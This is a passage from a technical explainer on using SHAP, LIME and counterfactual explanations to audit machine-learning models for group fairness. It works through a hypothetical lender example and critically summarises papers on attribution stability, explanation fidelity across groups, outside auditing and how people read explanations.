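mean score in A − mean score in B = Σ [ mean φᵢ in A − mean φᵢ in B ]

The term φ₀ drops out because it is the same for everybody, so the analyst must explain both groups against the same average. If the analyst used each group's own average instead, the SHAP values for both inputs would average zero within each group, and the 14 points would appear only as a difference between the groups' φ₀ values. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee local accuracy, so its group averages may not add up to the gap.

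For this lender, multiplying each weight by the difference in group averages (1 × 10 and 2 × 2) gives the same answer. SHAP values are more useful for complicated models, which have no such weights.

The SHAP software tutorial *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* applies this to 10,000 simulated loan applicants. In one version, women and men have the same true incomes and the same risk of default, but the records understate women's incomes. The model then predicts a higher risk for women, and the SHAP values correctly attribute the gap to reported income. They would look the same if women actually earned less. The lender's 10 points could likewise come from payslips that omit part of group B's income or from group B's lower wages. A lender can correct payslips more easily than it can remedy lower wages.

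Another version has two errors in its training data, one in women's job histories and one in their default records, which push the predictions in opposite directions. The overall gap is close to zero, but the SHAP values show both effects. If the only error is in women's default records and no input is correlated with sex, neither the gap nor the SHAP values reveal it.

### From scores to approvals and errors

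The gap between two groups' mean scores is a poor guide to the gap in their approval rates. If everyone in group A scored 67 and everyone in group B scored 53, the lender would approve them all despite the 14-point gap. In town two, the gap in mean scores is only 8.4 points, but the lender approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B.

To split the approval gap between the inputs, the analyst has to explain the decision itself, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The average applicant's values again replace any unknown inputs. Someone with an income of 45,000 and seven years of history gets a SHAP value of zero for both inputs, because every combination leads to approval. Someone with 30,000 and four years gets −0.5 for each. People with this second profile make up 20% of group A and 60% of group B, so each input has a mean SHAP value of −0.1 in group A and −0.3 in group B.

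| Share of the gap in town two | Explaining the score | Explaining the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 6.0 points | 20 percentage points |
| Credit history | 2.4 points | 20 percentage points |
| Total | 8.4 points | 40 percentage points |

Income accounts for about 70% of the score gap but only half of the approval gap. Whether "income causes most of the gap" is true of this lender therefore depends on which gap is meant.

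Explaining a gap in error rates also requires comparing only people with the same true outcome. In town one, the lender rejects 400 people in each group, so across all applicants neither input contributes to any gap. But among people who would repay, it rejects 50 of 500 in group A and 150 of 500 in group B. Among these people, the mean SHAP value of each input is −0.05 in group A and −0.15 in group B, so income and history each account for 10 percentage points of the 20-point gap in true positive rates. An analyst needs to know who would repay to find these contributions.

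*Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) gives a general version for models that predict a probability f(x). Each member of group A is assigned f(x)/p(A) and each member of group B is assigned −f(x)/p(B), where p(A) and p(B) are the groups' shares of the population. The average of these numbers over everyone is the difference between the groups' mean probabilities, so averaging the numbers' SHAP values splits that difference among the inputs. The difference equals the approval gap only if the lender approves people at random with the predicted probability. To explain gaps in error rates, the paper repeats the calculation among people with the same true outcome.

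They also tested whether a developer could hide a gap. They trained a neural network on the Adult census data and retrained it with a penalty for relying on sex. The contribution of sex fell to zero, but the gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the two networks made the same prediction in more than 98% of test cases. The contributions of marital status and of "relationship", a person's role in the household, had risen. Retraining can shift a gap from one input to another, but the contributions must still add up to the whole gap. An auditor who looked only at the contribution of sex would have missed the shift.

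In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) extend the approach to yes-or-no decisions and test whether each input's contribution to the gap is statistically significant. They point out that the choice of remedy depends on what each input contributes within each group. If income raises approval rates for both men and women, but more for men, giving it less weight narrows the gap by lowering both rates. If marital status raises men's rate and lowers women's, giving it less weight narrows the gap partly by raising women's rate.

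Their results on the census data conflict with those of Begley and colleagues. With most of the five attribution rules they tried, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues found that marital status put men at a disadvantage, while in the earlier study it was one of the main sources of the gap between the sexes. The reason may be that one method drops an absent input and the other fills in values from other people. An input's contribution depends on the model and the method as well as on the data.

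### Signed and absolute averages

Analysts often average the absolute values of attributions to find the most influential inputs, but this can completely hide a gap between groups. If everyone in group A earned 45,000 and everyone in group B earned 35,000, the average absolute SHAP value for income would be 5 in both groups. The signed averages, +5 and −5, would show the 10-point difference.

Signed averages can also hide effects that cancel out. If an input raises the scores of half the women by five points and lowers those of the other half by five, its signed average among women is zero. It makes sense to report both signed and absolute averages.

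In *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning* (2020), Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou, who worked at the credit reference company Experian, use both averages to define a kind of fairness. They imagine an outside auditor who builds a model of a lender's scores with group membership as an input. They call the lender "explicably fair" if the mean SHAP value of group membership is the same in both groups, and fair in a stronger sense if the mean absolute SHAP value of group membership is zero.

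The result depends on which other inputs the auditor's model includes. In town two, if group membership were the only input, its values would be +4.2 in group A and −4.2 in group B, a difference equal to the score gap of 8.4. If the auditor added income and history, both values would be zero and the lender would pass. Hickey and colleagues acknowledge that being explicably fair does not guarantee statistical fairness.

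### Distance to approval

Counterfactual explanations can also be averaged. Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, define the burden on a group as the average distance between its members and their nearest counterfactuals:

Burden(g) = average of d(x, x′) over the members of g

A higher burden means people in the group would have to change more to get the result they want. On the Adult data, among people with an unfavourable prediction, the burden was higher for Black people and for those in the "Other" category than for the remaining racial groups. The network behind this result reportedly classified 99.2% of test cases correctly, compared with around 85% for the networks that Begley and colleagues trained on the same dataset. A gap this large suggests that something may have gone wrong in training or testing.

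The burden among rejected applicants does not depend on how many people the lender rejects. Everyone rejected in town two needs 4,000 more in income, which is a distance of 0.5 if incomes typically vary by 8,000. The burden is therefore 0.5 in both groups, although the lender rejects three times as many people in group B. Counting approved applicants as zero would give 0.1 for group A and 0.3 for group B, but that difference comes entirely from the rejection rates.

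*On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant that combines burden with the false negative rate, the share of deserving people whom the model turns down. An auditor needs true outcomes to calculate this variant.

### Can explanations reveal a person's group?

In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) propose a test that uses whole sets of explanations instead of averages. They train a second model, the "inspector", to guess each person's group from the SHAP values of the first model's inputs. If the inspector cannot do better than chance, the first model satisfies what they call equal treatment. They measure the inspector's success by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

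They prove that equal treatment implies equal distributions of scores. A score is the sum of its SHAP values and a constant, so if the SHAP values carry no information about the group, neither does the score. The reverse does not hold. Suppose everyone in group A earns 45,000 and has 3.5 years of history, while everyone in group B earns 35,000 and has 8.5 years. The lender gives them all a score of 60, but the SHAP values are +5 for income and −5 for history in group A, and −5 for income and +5 for history in group B. An inspector could therefore identify every person's group from their SHAP values.

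The lender applies one formula to everyone, and the explanations differ because the applicants do. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, therefore goes too far in arguing that an inspector which beats chance proves that the model treats the groups differently. Whether it is fair to offset a low income with a long credit history is a separate question, and the AUC does not measure that.

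The test has an advantage over looking for proxies in the raw data. In a simulation by Mougan and colleagues, one input was correlated with group membership but had no effect on the outcome. An inspector trained on the inputs raised a false alarm, while one trained on the explanations did not. They also compared pairs of racial groups in recent US census data and found that a person's group was easier to identify from explanations than from predictions. Education was a strong proxy, and working hours mattered less.

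They also note that the test can run without true outcomes, which are often missing once a model is in use. Because it doesn't use outcomes, it cannot detect unequal errors. The best possible inspector would have an AUC of 0.7 in town two but 0.5 in town one, so the lender would pass the test in town one despite its unequal true positive rates.

### An experiment on three census samples

Papanikou and colleagues compared averaged explanations with measured gaps between groups. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They did this separately for the Adult dataset and for two samples from the 2023 US census survey, one of 203,278 people in California and one of 20,970 in Louisiana. They then applied LIME, SHAP and DiCE to 100 people (50 in Louisiana) per demographic group in each outcome category, such as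 true positives.

They also retrained each model without sex and, separately, without race. The table gives the gaps before and after, in percentage points.

| Gap | Adult | California | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women, favourable predictions | 16.5 → 15.2 | 10.8 → 6.4 | 25.6 → 12.9 |
| Men and women, true positive rate | 9.3 → 6.3 | 4.0 → 0.1 | 19.5 → 4.3 |
| White and Black people, favourable predictions | 9.9 → 10.2 | 13.7 → 12.4 | 26.1 → 15.5 |
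| White and Black people, true positive rate | 11.2 → 1.6 | 5.5 → 5.1 | 20.7 → 4.1 |

Removing the attribute greatly narrowed every gap in Louisiana. In Adult it narrowed the gaps in true positive rates, especially the racial one, but the gaps in favourable predictions hardly changed, and the racial one grew slightly. After the researchers removed sex, the SHAP values of inputs correlated with it increased, including marital status and relationship in Adult. Explanations are useful here because these increases suggest why the gap in favourable predictions remained.

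The experiment also shows that absolute averages can hide whether a feature counts for or against a group. In the Adult dataset, LIME gave sex almost the same average absolute contribution for men and women, but the signed averages showed that sex mostly counted against women.

Papanikou and colleagues conclude that explanations tend to show signs of unfairness where the group measures do, but their results only partly support this. For sex, the LIME and SHAP differences were both largest in Louisiana, as was the gap in predictions. But the SHAP difference was much smaller in Adult (0.014) than in California (0.076), although the gap in predictions was larger in Adult. For race in California, there was no SHAP difference, despite a gap of 13.7 points. For race in Adult, the LIME difference was almost zero (0.002), while the SHAP difference was −0.092, the opposite sign from Louisiana.

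One reason may be that, for the gap in favourable predictions, they averaged attributions only over people who had received such a prediction. These averages do not add up to the gap between groups. In town two, every approved applicant has values of +5 and +2, so the averages would be identical in both groups despite the gap in approvals. All the original models also had significant gaps in favourable predictions, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations would have looked different for a model without such a gap.

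The counterfactuals gave a clearer signal. Among people with unfavourable predictions, DiCE changed race 52 to 66 percentage points more often for Black people than for White people. In all three datasets, burden among these people was higher for women than for men and higher for Black people than for White people. The pattern was less consistent among people the model had wrongly turned down. In Louisiana, burden in this group was higher for men (3.62) than for women (3.20). Two of the 36 burden averages are above 20 and the rest are between 2 and 6, so a few extreme counterfactuals may have distorted those two.

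### Three uses of explanations in detecting hate speech

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked which uses of explanations help. They studied language models that classify online comments as toxic or not, and applied 16 variants of feature attribution methods to the words in each comment. They recorded how heavily each prediction relied on words that name a group, such as a race or religion. To measure bias independently of the explanations, they replaced those words with ones for another group and recorded how much the predicted probability changed.

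The better methods were good at picking out biased predictions. In one test on 4,000 predictions about comments that mention race, they flagged the half that relied most on the group words. Swapping those words changed the probability by about 5 percentage points on average in that half and by less than 0.1 in the other. When prompted to judge which predictions were biased, the same language model flagged only 86, and these were less sensitive to the swap than the rest. Occlusion, one of the best methods on some models, removes a word and records the change in output. This is so similar to swapping the word that some agreement between the two was to be expected.

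Explanations were not reliable for choosing the fairest of several models. No explanation method consistently did as well as swapping the words in a small validation set, which often takes less computing. Wang and colleagues suggest that training a model to be less biased also changes its attributions, so that attributions can be compared within a model but not between models. Neither the explanations nor direct measurements on the validation set did better than chance at predicting which models would have the smallest gaps in accuracy and error rates between groups.

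The third use was in training. They used explanations to penalize models for relying on group words, which consistently reduced gaps in false negative rates, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. But they needed a separate measurement of fairness, on validation data, to choose the strength of the penalty. They think this is why they got better results than an earlier study that chose it by accuracy.

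### Finding biased decisions one at a time

Group measures do not identify the people a biased model has harmed. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) argues that employers therefore can't direct human reviewers to the affected decisions, and rejected candidates have nothing specific to contest. The method scores each candidate twice, once with their actual sex, race and age group and once with those of the favoured groups, and flags the decision if the outcome changes.

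Barach tested the audit on a model he had trained on the Adult data, treating a high income as being selected for a job. The model selected women at 0.078 times the rate of men. The audit flagged 8.0% of 14,653 decisions. In 0.9% of all decisions, a rejected person would have advanced with the favoured attributes. That is about 130 people, few enough for a human to review every case. One of them scored 28.1 but would have scored 66.3 with those attributes.

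The audit also lists reasons for each change, but here they account for only 21.5 of the 38 points. They come from a simplified linear model of the scores, which fits this candidate poorly.

Barach reports that the size of the score change identifies flagged decisions with an AUC of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for group membership. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest changes would find 55% of the harmed candidates. But the method defines a biased decision by the same two scores used to calculate the change, so an auditor who has both can list every flagged decision without ranking them. The results do not show how well the method would find discrimination established by other evidence.

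Reversing every flagged decision raised the ratio for women from 0.078 to 0.449, still well below the four-fifths threshold. Barach attributes the remaining gap to education and working hours, which the method treats as legitimate but which are correlated with the protected attributes. The remedy is also uncomfortable, because much of the improvement in the ratio would come from turning people down. Of the 8.0% of decisions that change, 0.9% are rejections that become offers, so the other 7.1% must be offers that become rejections. Reversing them all would cut the share of candidates who advance from 12.8% to about 6.6%.

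The method would flag nobody in town two, since the lender's formula has no protected attributes to change. The auditor could treat credit history as a proxy and reset that too, but would first have to decide that it is not a legitimate reason to refuse a loan.

All of these methods need group labels, or at least a list of the words or inputs that stand for the groups. Explaining a gap in error rates also requires true outcomes. An auditor who has these should measure the gap first and then use explanations to narrow the search for its source. If income accounts for 10 points of the lender's 14-point gap, the next step is to check whether income is recorded accurately and whether it predicts repayment equally well in both groups. The second check requires repayment records.

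## How reliable explanations are and how people read them

Most models are too complicated for anyone to check their explanations by hand, so researchers have had to use experiments and proofs to test whether the explanations are accurate. Even an accurate explanation can mislead the person who reads it.

### Two formulas with the same decisions

In both towns, income and credit history rise and fall together. Every applicant has either 45,000 and seven years or 30,000 and four years. Suppose the lender trains its model again on the same records and gets a different formula:

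score = 60 + 0.4 × (income − 40) + 5 × (history − 6)

The rejected applicants still score 46 (60 − 4 − 10) and the others still score 67, so no decision changes. The explanations do.

| For an applicant with 30,000 and four years | Original formula | Retrained formula |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 46 | 46 |
| SHAP value for income | −10 | −4 |
| SHAP value for history | −4 | −10 |
| Extra income needed for approval | 4,000 | 10,000 |
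| Extra history needed for approval | 2 years | about 10 months |

Each explanation is correct for its own formula. The two formulas agree on every person's score in the records, so the records can't be used to tell which formula is better. But the main reason for the rejection is income under one formula and credit history under the other. If incomes typically vary by 8,000 and credit histories by two years, the closest counterfactual also changes, from 4,000 more in income to about ten more months of credit history.

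Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of correlated inputs can avoid this problem. They consider three properties an analyst might want from a ranking of inputs by importance. They write φⱼ(f) for the overall importance of input j in model f, for instance its average absolute SHAP value.

- A ranking is faithful to f if it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
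- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is complete if it puts one input above the other in every pair, with no ties.

Suppose training can produce a model f that relies more on income and a model f′ that relies more on history. A complete ranking must put either income or history first, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models. Putting income first is unfaithful to f′, and putting history first is unfaithful to f. Therefore, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

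That is the whole proof, and Caraker and colleagues also checked it by computer. It depends mainly on its premise, which statisticians call the Rashomon property, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The property holds when two inputs carry much the same information and matter about equally, and the training process involves chance. If the inputs are fully interchangeable, each ranks above the other in half of all training runs. Chance is essential. When the researchers switched off random sampling in their software, all 50 training runs produced the same ranking.

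### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common the problem is. On each, they trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models, which add up many small decision trees. The models differed only in their random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. In 71 of the datasets, at least one pair of inputs had a correlation above 0.5. The researchers called a dataset unstable if the less common order of any such pair appeared in more than 10% of the models, or at least three of the 20. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% among the rest.

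A dataset counts as unstable if even one pair is, and a large dataset has hundreds of pairs. The paper's introduction describes the result as a change in the "most important feature" in 68% of datasets, but the survey does not support that, since the two inputs that swap could be ninth and tenth in importance. The researchers regard 68% as a conservative figure because 20 models are too few to catch every unstable pair. But chance can also make stable pairs look unstable. A pair whose true rate is 5% has about a 7.5% chance of reaching three in 20, so a dataset with 30 such pairs would probably contain at least one that did.

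Correlated features can still keep a stable order in a ranking. In data on 32,581 loans from the lending platform Lending Club, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions. These two features never swapped places, and neither did the features in the other two correlated pairs.

It is less clear how much two inputs must differ for their order to stay the same across models. Caraker and colleagues ran two simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and the same small difference between the inputs' effects. The less common order appeared in 48% of the models in one simulation and in none in the other.

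The theorem concerns overall importance, but the researchers argue that rankings for individual cases are on average at least as unstable, because averaging over many cases removes some of the noise. They illustrate this with 10,000 simulated loan applications in which income was split into five correlated parts, such as salary, bonus and overtime. They trained 25 models and compared the main reason for rejecting the same person across models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason depended on the model.

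This could matter to a lender that must state its reasons for a refusal. But the five parts of income overlapped by design, and the most frequent swap, between salary and bonus, would make little difference to most applicants. A swap between income and credit history would matter more, because it would change what a rejected applicant should do next.

### Proxy audits and the model in use

An auditor might look for proxy discrimination by checking whether a suspected proxy ranks above a more legitimate input. Caraker and colleagues show that if the two inputs are strongly correlated and about equally important, the result of this check on a single trained model is close to a coin toss. Two auditors who each retrained the model would reach opposite conclusions about half the time.

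Suppose an auditor suspects that credit history is a proxy for sex. Going by the ranking, the auditor sees no cause for concern in the original formula, where income ranks first, but raises the alarm about the retrained formula, where credit history ranks first. Comparing approval rates would lead to the same conclusion about both formulas, because they produce the same rates.

The corollary is about retraining. An auditor often has to judge the one model that a lender is using, and that model's ranking is fixed. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this, so they go too far when they write that such an audit's conclusion depends on the seed and "not on the model's actual reliance on the protected attribute". The retrained formula does rely more on credit history, and an auditor who finds this is right about that formula but would be wrong to assume that the finding also holds for the next version.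 Many lenders update their models regularly, so a ranking from last year's audit may not describe the model in use today.

Correlated inputs are also a problem when the model is fixed, because SHAP needs a rule for filling in inputs that are still unknown. The lender's values of −10 and −4 come from treating income and history as independent, so history stays at its average of six years when only income is known. An analyst could instead fill in the history that usually goes with an income of 30,000, which here is four years. Whichever input comes first then moves the score from 60 to 46, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input −7. Both pairs are Shapley values for the same applicant and formula, and both add up to −14. Caraker and colleagues cite Krishna et al. (2022), which documents similar disagreements between explanation methods applied to one model.

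To deal with retraining, they give up completeness. In their method, DASH, the analyst trains at least 25 models with different seeds and averages each input's importance across them. Interchangeable inputs then come out about equal, and the analyst reports a tie. With 25 models, the swap rate usually falls below 1%, but this is not guaranteed. In data on Taiwanese credit card customers, two of the monthly bill amounts had a correlation of 0.946 and still swapped places 16% of the time.

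Averaging the lender's two formulas would give −7 for each input. This average is a sensible summary of what the training data can support, and it would keep an auditor from reading too much into one training run. Caraker and colleagues also recommend the method for notices of refusal, but that use is harder to defend because the average describes 25 models, only one of which made the decision to reject the applicant. If the lender uses the original formula, telling the applicant that income and history counted equally misinforms them about the decision, no matter how stable the explanation is. The method also takes 25 times as much training.

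### Explanations can be less accurate for some groups

A LIME explanation is only as good as its imitation of the original model. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured whether the quality of this imitation, which they call "fidelity", differs between groups of people. In its simplest form, fidelity is the share of cases where the imitation and the original model give the same yes-or-no output.

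The researchers trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets, without using group membership. They then explained each model with LIME, SHAP and two methods that imitate the whole model at once. The table shows how many percentage points LIME's fidelity for the worst-off group fell below the overall average.

| What the model predicts | Groups compared | Logistic regression | Neural network |
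|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (Adult) | Two sexes | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Student passes the bar exam | Five racial groups | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | Two sexes | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Defendant reoffends | Two racial groups | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The gaps are small for logistic regression, probably because LIME imitates a model with a weighted sum, and logistic regression is close to a weighted sum itself. For the neural networks, the gaps range from under one point to more than 20. The two methods that imitate a whole model have gaps of up to 13.5 points.

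The group with the worst explanations is not always the one people expect to be disadvantaged. For the neural network on the Adult data, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, and the worse-off sex was 6.9 points below the average. For both figures to be true, the worse-off sex must make up about two thirds of the data, which in Adult means men. Explanations may be more faithful for women because the network predicts low incomes for nearly all of them, a pattern that would be easy for an explanation to imitate.

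SHAP had no gaps as long as it used every input. This follows from local accuracy and is weaker evidence of quality than it may seem, because an explanation can match the output without dividing it correctly among the inputs. For example, values of −10 and −4 reproduce the score of 46 exactly, and so do −7 and −7. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanations to fewer inputs, SHAP had gaps too. This is the more realistic case, because explanations for ordinary readers usually have to be short.

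They also prove how uneven errors affect an audit. Suppose an auditor cannot use the original model and calculates the gap between two groups from the imitation instead. Counting an error as the imitation's prediction minus the model's, they show that

gap in the imitation − gap in the model = mean error in group A − mean error in group B

In town two, the lender's model approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B. If an imitation of the model approved 80% and 50%, its mean errors would be zero and 10 points, and the auditor would see a gap of 30 points instead of 40. Errors that shift both groups' approval rates by the same amount, or that cancel out within each group, would leave the gap unchanged.

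That last point makes the largest figures less alarming for a group-level audit. On the Adult data, LIME matched the neural network's yes-or-no answers much less often for one sex than for the other, but the mean errors for the two sexes differed by only 0.8 points. An auditor working from the imitations would have found nearly the right gap in average predictions. On the bar exam data, mean errors differed between racial groups by 3.8 points on average, which is enough to distort a small gap. Uneven fidelity affects individuals more directly, since people in the group with lower fidelity are more likely to get an explanation that does not fit their own case.

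Balagopalan and colleagues tried to repair LIME by giving extra weight to the cases where it imitated the model badly. This narrowed the gaps between groups on three of the four datasets, though some gaps of one or two points remained. They also simulated a law school admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations, and found that larger fidelity gaps led to less equal accuracy for men and women. They took the officer's behaviour from experiments on a different task, so the simulation shows how harm could arise but is a poor guide to how much harm to expect. Dai et al. (2022), which Balagopalan and colleagues describe as concurrent work, used other measures of explanation quality and also found that it can differ between groups.

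### Checking explanations from outside

The researchers who measured fidelity had access to the models, but rejected applicants do not, nor does a charity that collects their letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, asked how many cases such outsiders would need to check whether a company's explanations agree with its decisions.

In their framework, a local explanation consists of a region R around the case and a simple rule g that is supposed to hold there. For the applicant with 30,000 and four years, the lender might state that it rejects everyone who earns between 29,000 and 31,000 and has three to five years of history. The rule is true, since the highest score in that region is 49. The error of an explanation is the probability that the rule and the model disagree about a random case in the region:

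L(x) = Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R ]

The auditor chooses a tolerance γ and wants to estimate the share of explanations whose error is at least γ. The auditor has the decision and explanation for each of n randomly drawn cases and cannot query the model further.

Only cases that fall inside a region can show whether its rule is true. The crucial quantity is therefore λ, the probability that a random case falls inside the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe an auditing procedure that, up to logarithmic factors, needs at most

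1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

cases, where ε₁ is the allowed error in γ, as a proportion, and ε₂ is the allowed error in the estimated share. They also prove that no auditor can do much better in the worst case, because the number required grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. If 1% of applicants fall inside the lender's region, 1,000 records will contain about ten of them. If one in a million does, 1,000 records will almost certainly contain nobody except the person who received the explanation.

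Narrow regions are common because a complicated model behaves simply only over short distances. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. If an explanation of a case on the outer sphere uses a straight dividing line within a ball around that case, it must be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that share is less than one in a billion.

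This example is artificial, and the lower bound on the number of cases describes a worst case. Explanations of a model with few inputs may hold over wide regions, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that outsiders could check some of them. SHAP does not fit their framework because a SHAP value does not come with a region where it is supposed to hold. For models with many inputs, they conclude that an auditor needs more than decisions and explanations, perhaps access to the model's parameters or training data.

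Passing the check would show only that the explanations are consistent with the decisions. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a company can make the explanations of a biased model look harmless. They argue that an examiner who can test explanations against decisions would usually do better to test the decisions directly. In town two, 1,000 records with group labels would be plenty to reveal the gap in approval rates, no matter what the explanations were like or how narrow their regions were.

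Popoola and Sheppard state without qualification that explanation methods applied after training cannot certify that a model reaches its decisions in the same way for every group. This is plausible when the examiner can't see how the model works. An examiner doesn't need such a method for a model as simple as the lender's.

### Do readers notice unfairness?

Several experiments have tested whether people can recognise an unfair model from its explanations. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked more than 160 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to judge the fairness of predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. The predictions came from a logistic regression trained on the COMPAS data, with race among its inputs. Some participants saw a model trained on the raw data, in which race had a weight of 0.177. For the others, the researchers had first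 processed the data to reduce racial bias, which brought the weight to −0.036. The predictions came with one of four styles of explanation:

- the influence of each input on the model's predictions in general
- statistics about the outcomes of people in the same categories as the defendant
- changes to the defendant's details that would have changed the prediction
- similar cases from the training data.

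The first two styles describe the model as a whole, and the others justify a single prediction. Dodge and colleagues studied whether participants would notice that a model was biased overall, and whether they would notice individual cases in which a different race would have changed the prediction. They found that some styles made the same model seem less fair than others, and that different styles were better at exposing different problems. According to a later summary in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), explanations of single predictions helped people spot the individual cases, while explanations of the whole model made people more confident that they understood it and more inclined to think it fair.

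Participants' reactions also depended on what they already thought about using algorithms for such decisions and about considering race in them, so two people could read the same explanation and disagree about whether the model was fair.

The experiment made the individual cases easier to find than they would be in practice. The raw dataset contained only 23 predictions that would change if the defendant's race were changed, all close to the cutoff, and the researchers deliberately showed participants a large proportion of them. Race was also an explicit input, so participants who saw one of these cases did not have to work out that race was involved.

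Goyal and colleagues tested the harder case, in which a model discriminates through a proxy. Participants predicted whether borrowers on the lending site Prosper would repay on time. Most of the borrowers' details came from real records, but the researchers added a gender or a university, and some of the universities were women's colleges. They trained the model to be biased against women or against people from women's colleges. Participants saw the gender or the university, but not both.

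Each participant saw the model's predictions for ten borrowers and judged each borrower. Participants in half of the groups also saw how much each input had contributed to the predictions. Every set of ten had five women and five men, and the model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay on time. The researchers did not mention fairness until participants had finished. They then told all participants that the model favoured one gender, and told some groups which universities were associated with women. All participants then judged ten more borrowers.

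The explanations helped participants notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used the university. A bar next to the word "gender" on a chart is easy to interpret, but to see the same problem in a bar next to a university's name, a reader has to know who studies there. The credit history in the lender's explanations poses a similar difficulty.

More worryingly, with both kinds of bias, explanations made participants more likely to go along with the model, which made their own decisions less fair. This happened even when they had noticed that the model was biased.

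Telling people about the bias worked better in the proxy case. Participants were more likely to recognise the unfairness if they were told both that the model was biased and which universities were associated with women, or if they were given part of this information along with explanations. They then predicted repayment more often for the disadvantaged group. Some of the improvement may have come from hearing about fairness for the first time. But the helpful information was a comparison between groups and a correlation between an input and gender, and a local explanation contains neither.

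In two other experiments, both described by Goyal and colleagues, explanations did not reliably lead people to correct a model's unfair decisions. Schoeffer et al. (2024) found that people gave lower fairness ratings when explanations highlighted protected attributes. Lower ratings went with more decisions to overrule the model, some of which made the results less fair. In an experiment by Wang et al. (a different team from the one that studied hate speech), explanations led people to follow the model's bias and make less fair decisions, even after they could no longer see its predictions.

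Readers may also judge an explanation by whether they like the result. Deck and colleagues quote Shulner-Tal et al. (2022), who found that people may consider a favourable decision fair when given almost any style of explanation. If so, complaints from rejected applicants would be a biased sample of opinion about a lender, and the satisfaction of successful applicants would be poor evidence that the lender is fair.

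The participants in the studies by Dodge and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues were members of the public who saw a few cases. A professional auditor would probably know more about common proxies but would still need data on the groups to be sure.

### Explanations as a tool for developers

Defenders of explanations can accept all these results and reply that developers use explanations to find faults, which doesn't require the explanations to certify anything. Bordt and colleagues, who are among the strongest critics of explanations as a legal safeguard, agree with much of this. They distinguish cooperative contexts, such as debugging, in which everyone wants the model to work well, from adversarial ones, in which the giver and the recipient of the explanation have opposing interests. A bank that explains a refusal to a customer who suspects discrimination is in an adversarial context,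 because it has an incentive to make its decision hard to challenge. The same bank can be in a cooperative context when its own analysts examine the same model, since they want to find mistakes before customers do.

The technical problems are also less serious for developers. They can run the model on as many new cases as they like, so they can check an explanation even when it covers only a narrow region. They can also retrain the model with different seeds to see whether a ranking holds. A wrong explanation wastes some of their time, whereas a rejected applicant may spend a year trying to improve the wrong thing. A single explanation can also be very useful to a developer, as when one revealed that the newsgroup classifier relied on words such as "Posting".

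A developer still has to test whether a suspected fault is the real cause. Suppose the lender is using the retrained formula and a developer notices that credit history accounts for −10 of the −14 points. The developer suspects a proxy, removes credit history and trains the model once more. Because income and history move together in town two, the new formula could be

score = 60 + 1.4 × (income − 40)

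Applicants who earn 30,000 would still score 46, and those who earn 45,000 would still score 67. Credit history would no longer appear in any explanation, but the lender would still approve 80% of group A and 40% of group B.

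## Measures of group fairness and the data they need

The developer who removed credit history and found the same gap in approval rates was using one measure of group fairness. Other measures compare groups by the lender's error rates, by how often approved applicants repay, or by how often applicants with the same score repay. The measures are meant to detect different kinds of unfairness and need different data.

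Suppose the lender opens in a third town, where 1,000 people from each group apply for a loan. This time the base rates differ. In group A, 600 people would repay, but in group B only 300 would.

| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, rejected | Would default, approved | Would default, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 480 | 120 | 80 | 320 |
| Group B | 240 | 60 | 140 | 560 |

In both groups, the lender approves 80% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default. The eight counts of applicants by group, repayment outcome and lending decision are enough to calculate every measure below except calibration, which also requires the applicants' scores.

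| Measure | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants approved | 56% | 38% | Groups and decisions |
| Equal opportunity | Share of would-be repayers approved | 80% | 80% | Groups, decisions and true outcomes |
| Equalized odds | The same share, and the share of would-be defaulters approved | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Groups, decisions and true outcomes |
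| Predictive parity | Share of approved applicants who repay | 85.7% | 63.2% | Groups and outcomes of those approved |
| Calibration within groups | Share who repay at each score | Depends on scores | Depends on scores | Groups, scores and true outcomes |

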